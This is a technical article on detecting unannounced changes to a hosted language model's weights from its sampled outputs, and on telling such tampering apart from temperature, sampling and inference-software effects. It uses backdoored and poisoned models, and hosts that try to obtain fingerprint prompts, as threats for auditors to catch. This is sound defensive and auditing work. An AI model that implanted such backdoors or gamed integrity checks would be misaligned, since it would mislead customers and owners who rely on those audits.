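# Detecting weight tampering in language models from sampled outputs, and telling it apart from a change of temperature

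## What an API reveals and what counts as tampering

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that its developer set by training. Most users don't have access to the weights. They send a prompt to a company's application programming interface (API), the company's servers run the model, and the API returns text. Customers pay for a model by name, and they have little besides that name to show that today's answers come from the same model they tried last month.

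Weight tampering here means any unannounced change to the parameters behind such a name, whether or not it is malicious. A host that swaps in a compressed copy to save memory has tampered with the weights, just as an intruder has. Detecting the change from outside requires statistics, because an intact model gives different answers to the same prompt. It also requires ruling out changes to how answers are drawn, because a host can alter that without touching the weights, most simply by changing a setting called temperature.

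### How a model draws one token

At each position the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256 of them, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, note. The serving software divides each logit $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

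Most of what follows uses an example from *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for detecting tampering. In the example, a model begins its answer to a prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 give these percentages at temperature 1, because their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, and each is divided by the total of 10. At temperature 0.5 the logits double, the exponentials become 36, 9 and 1, and the model answers "Yes" 78% of the time, "Sure" 20% and "No" 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Yes" approaches 100%.

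Most hosts then cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely, so k = 2 would remove "No" and leave "Yes" at 67% and "Sure" at 33%. Nucleus or top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical thresholds for Claude models. The tokens that remain form the support. With top-p sampling, temperature can change the support too. If p = 0.95, all three tokens remain at temperature 1, because "Yes" and "Sure" total only 90%. At temperature 0.5 they total 98%, so "No" is removed.

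Finally, the software draws one of the remaining tokens at random, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A different draw early on can completely change the rest of the answer, which is one reason several detection methods use only the first token.

### What comes back, and who controls the settings

An auditor who sees only the returned text has black-box access. Some APIs also report token probabilities, usually as logarithms, which gives the auditor grey-box access. An auditor who holds the weights has white-box access. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared eleven providers in March 2025. Seven reported a log probability for at least the chosen token, while Amazon Bedrock, Nebius AI, Mistral and Anthropic reported none. Even where grey-box access exists, an auditor cannot depend on it. After researchers used an option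 for biasing individual tokens to reconstruct full sets of logits, several large providers removed or restricted that option.

Providers also differ in how much control they give users over sampling. In the same comparison, seven providers let the user set all the usual parameters, while Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only some. A user who requests temperature 1 has no proof that the server applies it, and Gao and colleagues include incorrectly implemented decoding parameters among the distortions an audit may find.

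### What can change behind an unchanged name

| Change | What happens | Do the served weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on new data | Yes |
| Backdoor | Fine-tuning on poisoned data, so that a chosen trigger sets off a chosen behaviour | Yes |
| Quantization | Storage of the weights at lower numerical precision | Yes |
| Replacement | Another model, often a smaller one, answers instead | Yes |
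| System prompt | New hidden instructions precede the user's text | No |
| Temperature, top-k, top-p | The same logits lead to different draws | No |
| Inference software or hardware | A compiler, chip or bug alters the arithmetic | No |
| Routing | Requests go to a different server | Only if that server holds other weights |

Providers make many of these changes to save money. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that sells Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters but serves the 70-billion-parameter version, or a copy at 8-bit precision. They also describe a more innocent case, in which a provider under heavy load sends requests to a less busy variant fine-tuned on different data. Both cases are weight tampering by the definition above.

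A change can do harm without altering the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates put modified system prompts into Grok, the chatbot on the platform X. The fix was to restore the original text. A wrong temperature is even easier to fix, since the host can reset it and the user can often override it in the request. Once the weights have changed, though, every earlier safety test and benchmark score describes a model that is no longer being served. Rerunning the usual tests may not help, because *RESF* (Hu and colleagues) points out that a backdoored model can behave normally on standard benchmarks. The owner has to restore a known copy and find out who altered the weights. It would be a bad mistake either to accuse a host of tampering because of a temperature setting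 or to dismiss a backdoor as sampling noise.

The size of a change in a model's outputs is a poor guide to its cause. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu et al., 2026) collected answers from 41 model versions under nine sampling settings and compared them using the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model by 0.975 on average, while two different models of the same family were only 0.943 apart. Both values are so close to the maximum that the gap between them is weak evidence, but the Wasserstein-2 distance, which has no maximum, put them in the same order (3.05 against 2.73). An auditor therefore has to check which tokens became more or less likely, and whether any single temperature could have produced that change.

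### Two incidents at Anthropic

In August 2025 users of Claude began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping faults.

The routing fault came first, on 5 August, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. At first this affected only 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18%. An outside auditor could easily have missed the fault. If each request had been assigned a server independently, five test queries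 would have had a 4% chance of meeting the fault in early August and a 58% chance in the worst hour. But the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that began on a wrong server tended to stay there, while other users saw no problem.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. A performance optimization occasionally gave high probability to tokens that did not fit the context, so the reply to an English question could contain a few Thai or Chinese characters. The fault was in the software that generates tokens, and Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September.

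The sampler fault is the most instructive for anyone designing a test. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the compiler carried out some operations at 32 bits, so different parts of the computation could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the top k tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

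Suppose this happened to the three-token example, so that "Yes" vanishes and the model answers "Sure" 75% of the time and "No" 25%. No temperature can produce this change, because dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes their order. A test that accounts only for temperature would wrongly report altered weights.

Anthropic attributed the decline to "infrastructure bugs alone" and described no altered parameters in any of the three faults. It did not state whether the servers for the million-token window ran the same parameters as the ordinary ones. If they did not, misrouted customers were temporarily served different weights under the same name, whatever the company's intentions. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and about a month passed between the first fault and the first fix.

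A similar episode in spring 2026 had causes further from the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the company's products. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a caching change with a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop from that line. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes the company's developer account as saying that the models themselves "didn't regress" and that the API was unaffected. If so, even a perfect test of the weights behind the API would have found no change that spring, although the users' complaints were justified.

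### Two auditors

The information an auditor had before the change limits what they can conclude. A company that trains a model and rents a cloud host to serve it has the weights, so it can search for fingerprint prompts, whose answers change when the weights change slightly. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the owner prepares these prompts with white-box access, a trusted third party stores and distributes them, and anyone can then test the host through the ordinary API. The suspect is the host, which may have compressed the model to save money or let someone implant a backdoor, and may try to get the fingerprint prompts so it can answer them correctly.

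An ordinary user has no weights and no such prompts. Chauvin and colleagues write for this user, who queries the endpoint once to set a baseline and again later to look for a change. The user can learn only whether the model differs from the one that answered the first time. If the host had already replaced the model by then, the baseline comes from the replacement. Users of open-weight models can instead run the published weights themselves and compare the outputs with the endpoint's. Gao and colleagues use the same test for both situations.

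Users are in the weakest position when nobody planned a baseline. During the 2026 episode, Stella Laurenzo audited Claude Code from existing logs, which comprised 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ (2026). She found that the tool had shifted from researching first to editing first and that its reasoning had become shallower, which is consistent with the faults the company later admitted. But the tasks in old logs vary, so a change in the tasks can look like a change in the model. Behaviour inside a product also cannot show whether the weights or the surrounding software changed. Repeating a fixed set of questions removes the first problem. techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that puts the same 78 hard questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day through Claude Code and runs a control model alongside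 it. It showed no change through 23 October 2026. A widely read complaint about the model appeared the next day, after the period these results cover. The tracker also fixes the reasoning effort, so it could not have detected a change in the default effort like the one in March.

### Fingerprints that should break and fingerprints that should not

The word "fingerprint" also has a nearly opposite use. A developer who suspects a rival of copying its model wants a fingerprint that survives the rival's changes to the copy. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called LLMPrint. Each of its prompts leads the base model to prefer one of two randomly chosen tokens by a small margin. To test a suspect model, the owner counts how many of these preferences the suspect shares and compares the count with a threshold. The trial covered five base models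 with 463 further-trained and 233 quantized descendants, and recognising a descendant counted as success.

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), lists robustness to modification among the goals of ownership fingerprinting. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) lists fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and different sampling parameters as changes that an ownership check may have to withstand. Tamper detection has to withstand only the change in sampling parameters. A fine-tuned copy of Llama should pass an ownership test as Llama but fail an integrity test, because somebody has changed its weights.

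The decision rules differ accordingly. LLMPrint tolerates a number of flipped preferences. Bai and colleagues record every token that the intact model is likely to produce at a given position under typical settings, and they treat a single token from outside that set as proof of tampering. (Older methods, made for image classifiers, recorded only the top answer, which breaks down once answers are random.)

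### The test and its vocabulary

The auditor tests the null hypothesis that the model is unchanged against the alternative that it has changed. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an unchanged model, and its power is how often it flags a changed one. Gao and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate at 5% and, with an average of ten samples per prompt, reached a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. At that false-alarm rate, testing an unchanged endpoint daily would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

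The number of answers a test needs depends on how far apart the two distributions are, as measured by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. This is the average evidence each answer supplies, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose tampering changes the example's 60/30/10 distribution to 50/30/20. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.047, and it takes about 63 answers on average for the evidence to favour "changed" by twenty to one. Halving a small change roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, so if the tampering goes only half as far, to 55/30/15, the divergence falls to 0.013 and the test needs about 230 answers.

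Fisher information measures how strongly a prompt's output distribution responds to small changes in the weights. For a slight change $\Delta$, the divergence between the original and altered output distributions is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the prompt's Fisher information matrix. The auditor cannot choose $\Delta$, but can detect the same tampering from fewer answers by choosing a prompt with high Fisher information.

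All of this assumes that "unchanged" means a single distribution. Cai and colleagues treat it that way when they apply the test of Gao and colleagues. They assume that the reference and the API use the same decoding parameters, so a host that only lowers the temperature counts as having changed the model. The hypotheses in *RESF* concern the weights themselves. An intact model may then answer at any reasonable temperature, so "unchanged" covers a family of distributions and the null hypothesis is composite. The test may report tampering only when the answers fit no member of that family, and this can require many more answers. In the earlier example, the tampered model answers 50/30/20, while the untouched model at a temperature of about 1.9 would answer 48/33/19. If the auditor has to accept that temperature as legitimate, telling the two apart at the same odds takes more than 1,100 answers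 instead of 63.

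## Why recording the most likely answer fails

Researchers designed the first fingerprints of this kind for image classifiers, networks that score every label in a fixed list and return the one that best fits a picture. A classifier draws nothing at random, so the same weights always give the same picture the same label. To check a hosted classifier, its owner only had to find pictures whose labels would change if the weights did, and record the labels the original model gave them. The equivalent for a language model is a top-1 fingerprint, a record of the most likely answer to each prompt.

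### One flipped label as proof

He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, called such pictures sensitive samples. Their method starts from an ordinary photograph $x$ and the intact weights $W$, and measures how strongly the classifier's output $f$ responds to the weights:

$$S(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2$$

$S$ is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output score with respect to every weight. The method then adjusts the pixels in small steps that increase $S$, and stops before the photograph looks unusual, since a host that recognised a test picture could treat it differently. One picture is not always enough, because if a neuron (a single unit of the network) outputs zero for that picture, small changes to the weights that carry its output onward do not affect the label. He and colleagues therefore chose sets of pictures that together activate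 as many neurons as possible.

One sensitive picture was enough to detect a backdoor in a face-recognition network in 94.1% of trials, two were enough in 99.8%, and three were enough in all of them. Compression was harder to detect. When the host stored an image classifier's weights at 8 bits instead of 32, one picture revealed the change in only half the trials, and it took ten to reach 99.96%. Ordinary pictures did far worse. When an attacker had retrained a traffic-sign network to misread stop signs, two ordinary pictures revealed the change 10.6% of the time, while two sensitive ones almost always did.

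Some later methods used inputs near the decision boundary, where two labels tie for first place. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it. Small random changes to the code produced natural-looking pictures clustered around the boundary. The method needed only black-box access to the classifier, and each check used about seven pictures. It treated a model as altered if even one label was wrong, and it detected every attack tried in under ten queries.

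The rule was sound because an unchanged classifier could not return a label different from the one recorded. The false-alarm rate was zero however many pictures the auditor sent, so each extra picture could only improve the chance of detecting tampering. This is why He and colleagues reported no false positives. Only a change in the weights would alter the label of a picture near the boundary, and even a slight change would be enough.

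### The same rule on a sampled answer

A language model that samples its answers does not have that stability. Take the earlier example, in which the intact model answers "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. The owner records "Yes". An untouched model then gives a different answer to 40% of queries, and over five queries the chance of at least one mismatch is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. More confident prompts help less than one might expect:

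| Probability of the recorded answer | At least one mismatch in 1 query | In 5 queries | In 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

An untampered model will sometimes sample an answer other than the recorded one, and each such mismatch is a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm over a hundred queries at 5%, the recorded answer to each query would need a probability of about 99.95%.

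Nucleus sampling partly solves this problem. If the host uses a top-p of 0.99 and one token has 99% of the probability, the model returns that token every time because no other token can be sampled. This is guaranteed only while the settings stay the same. Suppose a single other token has the remaining 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 lowers the first token's probability to 97.9%, so the second can be sampled again and an honest host starts to produce mismatches.

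A mismatch is also weak evidence of tampering. The tampering in the earlier example changes 60/30/10 to 50/30/20, which raises the mismatch rate from 40% to 50%, so a mismatch is only 1.25 times as likely with tampering as without it. If tampering instead swapped the probabilities of the two less likely answers, giving 60/10/30, "No" would become three times as common. A test that only checks whether the answer was "Yes" could not detect this change, because the mismatch rate would stay at 40%.

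Asking the same question many times and recording only the most common answer gives a consistent result when one answer is well ahead, but in that case it misses modest tampering. "Yes" is the most common answer in about 99% of fifty-answer samples from the intact model, and still in about 95% after the change to 50/30/20. Fifty answers contain most of the evidence needed to tell the two models apart, which was estimated earlier to take about 63 answers, but recording only the most common one discards nearly all of that evidence.

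When two answers are almost equally likely, the vote is unreliable. With probabilities of 51% and 49%, a vote over 101 draws picks the less likely answer 42% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes roughly 6,800 draws. If the owner had also found the reference answer by a vote of 101 draws, the two votes would disagree about half the time even without tampering. But these close contests are the ones in which a small change to the weights can alter the winner. Near-ties were useful with pictures because the classifier still returned one fixed label, whereas a language model at ordinary temperatures gives each of two nearly tied answers about half the time.

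### Classifier methods tried on a language model

In their paper on RESF, Hu and colleagues tested both classifier methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned to implant a backdoor, and did this in three ways: by training all the weights, by training only the last three layers, and by LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added alongside them. To give the classifier methods a label to compare, they treated the most probable token at a fixed position as the class. They also ran their own statistical test on prompts that they had not optimised for sensitivity. The detection rates, with one fingerprint each, were:

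| What the attacker trained | Method of He and colleagues | Method of Wang and colleagues | RESF test, unoptimised prompts | RESF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 15.4% | 11.1% | 23.7% | 89.4% |
| Last three layers | 13.1% | 14.2% | 15.3% | 62.1% |
| LoRA | 12.1% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 42.3% |

The classifier methods caught between 11% and 15% of the poisoned models. Hu and colleagues attribute this poor performance to false positives, saying that random sampling often flips the top token and causes intact models to be flagged. But their comparison gives no false-alarm rate for either classifier method, and the low detection rates are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because a detector that flags intact models when their answers flip should flag altered models for the same reason. On a prompt like the 60/30/10 example, it would flag 40% of intact models and probably at least as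 many altered ones.

A simpler explanation is possible if Hu and colleagues took the label from the model's probabilities. Sampling could not then have changed the label, and the low detection rates would mean that poisoning usually left the top token unchanged. The test would have lacked power, and false alarms would have played no part. Hu and colleagues also adapted the method themselves, so a better adaptation might catch more. The column for unoptimised prompts shows that a statistical test gains only a little when the prompts are insensitive. Most of RESF's lead comes from using access to the weights to choose prompts.

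### Temperature zero

An auditor who repeats the same request at temperature zero can still get different answers. At this setting, the software takes the token with the highest logit at every step, which is known as greedy decoding, so the language model should behave like a classifier and give the same answer each time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A graphics chip that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times returns identical results, which is evidence against the common explanation that parallel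 processors finish in an unpredictable order. The order changes because the software splits up its additions differently depending on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get slightly different logits and, where two tokens are nearly tied, a different token.

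The lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so an auditor who had recorded it in full would have seen a mismatch in 92% of runs. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. The answers diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A fingerprint that used only the first token would have matched every time, but one that depended on the 103rd would have failed on 0.8% of queries, giving a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent queries.

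The effect persists in newer software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one fixed prompt on Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the answer diverged at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 reproduced the original answer. This shows that divergence can happen, but one prompt isn't enough to measure how often.

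Servers can avoid the problem with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 of the lab's answers were identical with this software, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. Only the host can decide to accept the slowdown, and even then the answers are reproducible only on the same hardware and software.

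Changing the inference software causes a different kind of error, which can be large and permanent. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compares five inference engines with a reference implementation, running the same weights on the same chip with greedy decoding and one request at a time. In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave a different final answer to 27% of 1,319 school mathematics problems when it ran on the Ollama engine instead of the reference. Its score on those problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across the engines.

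Much of the largest gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token even when set not to modify the prompt, and it penalised repeated words by default. Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected for such defaults. For example, when two tokens had exactly equal logits, the reference always picked the one with the lower index, while the engine LMDeploy picked whichever its parallel hardware happened to process first.

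For most engines, the mathematics scores did not change across twelve repeated runs. If a host switches engines, a top-1 fingerprint may therefore break and stay broken, just as it would after a change of weights, and repeating the query will not distinguish the two causes. Pape and colleagues did find that the five most probable tokens usually stayed nearly the same across engines until the answers diverged, so the top token evidently changes more easily than the set of five.

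Greedy decoding can miss tampering when one token is clearly ahead. At temperature zero, the intact 60/30/10 model and the tampered 50/30/20 model both always answer "Yes", so no number of queries will separate them. To change the answer, tampering would have to close the 0.69 logit gap between "Yes" and "Sure". For a token at 99% with one alternative, the gap is 4.6. Chauvin and colleagues prove that if a single token leads, the signal from a small weight change vanishes as the temperature approaches zero. The signal survives on prompts where two tokens tie, but an intact server may give either answer to those prompts, so a record of one answer is useless there too.

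Some endpoints do not offer temperature zero. AWS's documentation for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, lists 1.0 as the only temperature a user may set, with a top-p of at least 0.99. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, omitted the temperature field for three Claude models for this reason and sent 1.0 to Kimi-K3, as its vendor requires. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), a study of generated code, planned to use temperature zero with five providers, but two endpoints did not accept the setting, so their models ran at the default.

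A service may ignore a temperature setting without returning an error, which leaves the auditor with no warning. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's own API returns an error if a user sets a temperature for one of its reasoning models, but the gateway used for the exam accepted the request and dropped the setting. An auditor using such a gateway would believe the answers were greedy when the model was still sampling them, and would take the first "Sure" as proof of tampering. Even endpoints that accept a temperature of zero may treat it as a special case. Chauvin and colleagues found that many behave differently at exactly zero than the trend at low temperatures would predict, and they suspect hard-coded rules.

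### What to record instead

Temperature zero is still useful if the auditor doesn't treat a single mismatch as proof of tampering. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) suggest sending greedy queries to a host of an open-weight model and replaying the answers through a trusted copy. At each position, the auditor measures how far the copy's logit for the returned token falls below its highest logit, then averages over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest machines produce. Some mismatches are unavoidable. Even with synchronised random draws, host and copy agreed on only a little over 98% of tokens in their tests. If 2% of tokens differ for innocent reasons, a 300-token answer from an honest host will contain about six mismatches, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 0.2%.

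An auditor who sees only sampled text can keep a rule close to the old one by using the permitted sets of Bai and colleagues. If the set contains every token the intact model can produce, a single token outside it is again proof of tampering. If the set covers only 99% of the probability, a hundred draws from an untouched model have a 63% chance of including at least one token outside it, the same as when a single recorded answer has 99% probability. The auditor has to know how much probability the set leaves out and allow for it.

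Checking answers against a permitted set also cannot detect a change that only alters the probabilities of permitted answers. In the running example, "Yes", "Sure" and "No" are all permitted, so the tampered 50/30/20 model would pass every time. Detecting it requires the recorded probabilities and a statistical test of whether the observed counts differ from them by more than chance or a legitimate change of temperature could explain.

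## How temperature and weight changes move the output probabilities

To build a test that accepts any reasonable temperature, we need to know which probabilities a change of temperature can produce. Temperature is a single number, so changing it can produce only a small set of them. A weight change can move each token's logit separately, so most weight changes produce probabilities that no temperature could.

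### The temperature family

Suppose the owner recorded probabilities $p_i$ at temperature $T_0$ and the host now samples at $T_1$ from the same logits. Each $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T_0)$. The new probability is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T_1)$, which is the old exponential raised to the power $T_0/T_1$. After rescaling so that the total is 1,

$$q_i(\beta) = \frac{p_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\beta}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{T_0}{T_1}$$

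β is the sharpening exponent, and the distributions for all positive values of β make up the temperature family. The formula uses only the recorded probabilities, so the auditor needs neither the logits nor $T_0$. For the same reason, the auditor can infer only the ratio of the two temperatures from the answers. Hu and colleagues restrict β to values of 1 or more, which fits their practice of recording at the high end of the expected temperatures. If a host samples at a higher temperature than the one used for the recording, β is below 1.

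Halving the temperature gives β = 2, which squares each probability. In the running example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by their total of 0.46 gives 78.3%, 19.6% and 2.2%, the same result as doubling the logits earlier.

The formula is easier to use in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{q_i}{q_j} = \beta\,\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

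A temperature change multiplies every log-odds by the same β. Since β is positive, no log-odds changes sign, so the tokens keep their order and tied tokens stay tied. The ratio of any two log-odds also stays the same, because β cancels. The table compares halving the temperature with two weight changes, using unrounded probabilities.

| | Yes/Sure/No | ln(Yes/Sure) | ln(Sure/No) | First divided by second |
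|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 60/30/10 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| Temperature halved | 78/20/2 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.63 |
| Weights changed | 78/5/17 | 2.75 | −1.22 | −2.2 |
| Weights changed | 50/30/20 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.26 |

"Yes" has a probability of 78% in both the second and third rows, so an auditor who counted only "Yes" could not tell a lower temperature from an altered model. The other two tokens show the difference, because "No" has become more likely than "Sure" in the third row, which no temperature can cause. The alteration in the last row is harder to tell from a temperature change because the order is intact and only the ratio of log-odds has changed, from 0.63 to 1.26.

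Looking at which tokens gained probability also provides a quick check. Lowering the temperature multiplies each probability by a factor that is larger for likelier tokens. Here the factors are 1.30 for "Yes", 0.65 for "Sure" and 0.22 for "No". Raising the temperature reverses the pattern, so less likely tokens get larger factors. In the 78/5/17 case the factors are 1.30, 0.17 and 1.70. The middle token lost probability while both the more likely and the less likely token gained, which no change of temperature does.

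These rules apply to one token at a time. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) stresses that temperature acts on each token given the tokens before it, and not on the probability of the text as a whole. A change of temperature can therefore reverse the order of complete answers by probability. Suppose "Sure" is always followed by a full stop, while "Yes" is followed by one of three equally likely tokens. At temperature 1, "Sure." is the most common answer at 30%, and each of the three "Yes" answers has 20%. At temperature 0.5, with the same weights, each "Yes" answer has 26% and "Sure." has less than 20%.

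The rule also fails if the auditor groups tokens. If the auditor counts "Sure" and "No" together as "other", halving the temperature moves the split from 60/40 to 78/22. That multiplies the log-odds by 3.2 instead of 2, so the auditor would infer a temperature of 0.32. The auditor therefore has to compare individual tokens at a fixed position after a fixed prefix. This isn't possible with a model that reasons privately before it answers, because its first visible token follows a different hidden passage each time.

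### Which tokens can appear

Changing the temperature doesn't change which k tokens are most likely, so the top-k set stays the same. Temperature zero is an exception in practice, because only the top token is ever drawn. A nucleus set can change with temperature because it depends on the probabilities themselves.

In the earlier example with a top-p of 0.95, "No" could appear at temperature 1 but not at 0.5. Its share falls to 5% at a temperature of about 0.68, and below that temperature top-p excludes it. At 0.5 the model answers "Yes" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20%.

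A temperature change can also produce a token that is missing from the owner's recording. If the owner recorded at temperature 0.67, the recording lists only two tokens. A host running the original weights at 0.70 will return "No", which is not one of them, in about 5% of its answers, so a hundred queries will almost certainly include it. An auditor who treats an unrecorded token as proof of tampering would then wrongly accuse the host.

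Hu and colleagues justify such a rule by saying that changing the temperature cannot give probability to tokens not seen before. This is true without truncation, because softmax gives every token some probability, and true of a fixed top-k set, but false under nucleus sampling, which they used when recording. They set the temperature to 0.7 and top-p to 0.99, and kept only tokens above 1%. Consider a prompt on which one token has 99.2% at that temperature and another has 0.8%. The first token alone exceeds the top-p threshold, so the second is never recorded. At temperature 1, the log-odds between them shrink from 4.82 to 3.37, the second token rises to 3.3%, and top-p no longer removes it. In their limitations section, they concede that false alarms become more common when an intact model runs at a higher temperature than the recording.

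The log-odds between the tokens that remain after truncation still follow the formula. Truncation divides all their probabilities by the same total, which cancels in every ratio. The log-odds between "Yes" and "Sure" are 1.39 at 80/20, the same as at 78/20/2.

The order in which software applies temperature and truncation also matters with top-p, though not with top-k. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, describes earlier systems that applied temperature first and top-k second. If the software applied top-p first, it would choose the nucleus from the original 60/30/10 and keep "No". Temperature 0.5 would then give 78/20/2 instead of 80/20. Two hosts with the same weights and published settings could therefore differ in whether they can output "No".

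### How many answers it takes to see a change

A small temperature change is hard to see at all. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, derive how hard as part of the case for IRIS, an audit designed to ignore temperature. The derivation is short. With the recording made at temperature 1, β is simply $1/T$. Define

$$A(\beta) = \ln \sum_i e^{\beta z_i}$$

The slope of this curve at β is the average logit of the tokens the model draws, and its second derivative is their variance, $V$. Writing out the KL divergence of the new distribution, the one at β, from the recorded one gives

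$$D = A(1) - A(\beta) + (\beta-1)\,A'(\beta)$$

This is the gap, measured at 1, between the curve and the tangent that touches it at β. Close to the point where a tangent touches a curve, the gap grows with the square of the distance, so

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,V\,(\beta-1)^2$$

In the running example the logits are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their average, weighted by the probabilities, is 1.40, and their variance is 0.315. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.9 raises β to 1.11 and moves the probabilities only to 62.5%, 29% and 8.5%. The divergence is about ½ × 0.315 × 0.0123, or 0.002 per draw, so an auditor would need about 1,600 answers to detect the change at the odds of twenty to one used earlier.

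The formula is accurate only for small changes. Halving the temperature produces a divergence of 0.091, which takes 33 answers to detect, but the formula gives 0.158.

The number of answers needed to detect a temperature change also depends on the prompt. If all the live tokens are tied, $V$ is zero and temperature has no effect on them. Zhang and colleagues put $V$ between 1 and 5 for plausible next-token distributions near temperature 1, so detecting a change from 1.0 to 0.9 would take roughly 100 to 490 answers. They also show that $V$ equals $T^3$ times the rate at which the distribution's entropy rises with temperature. A temperature change is therefore easiest to detect on prompts where a small rise in temperature makes the model's answers much more varied.

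Their measurements broadly agree with their theory. They score visibility by AUROC, the chance that an audit ranks a changed endpoint as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. Neighbouring temperatures in the normal range scored about 0.58, which they present as a match for the 0.57 to 0.59 they say their theory predicts for a single draw when the temperature goes from 1 to 1.5. The match is weak evidence because their own conversion formula gives 0.55 to 0.60 for values of $V$ between 1 and 5, and because each measured score pooled eight responses rather than a single draw, according to the figure's caption.

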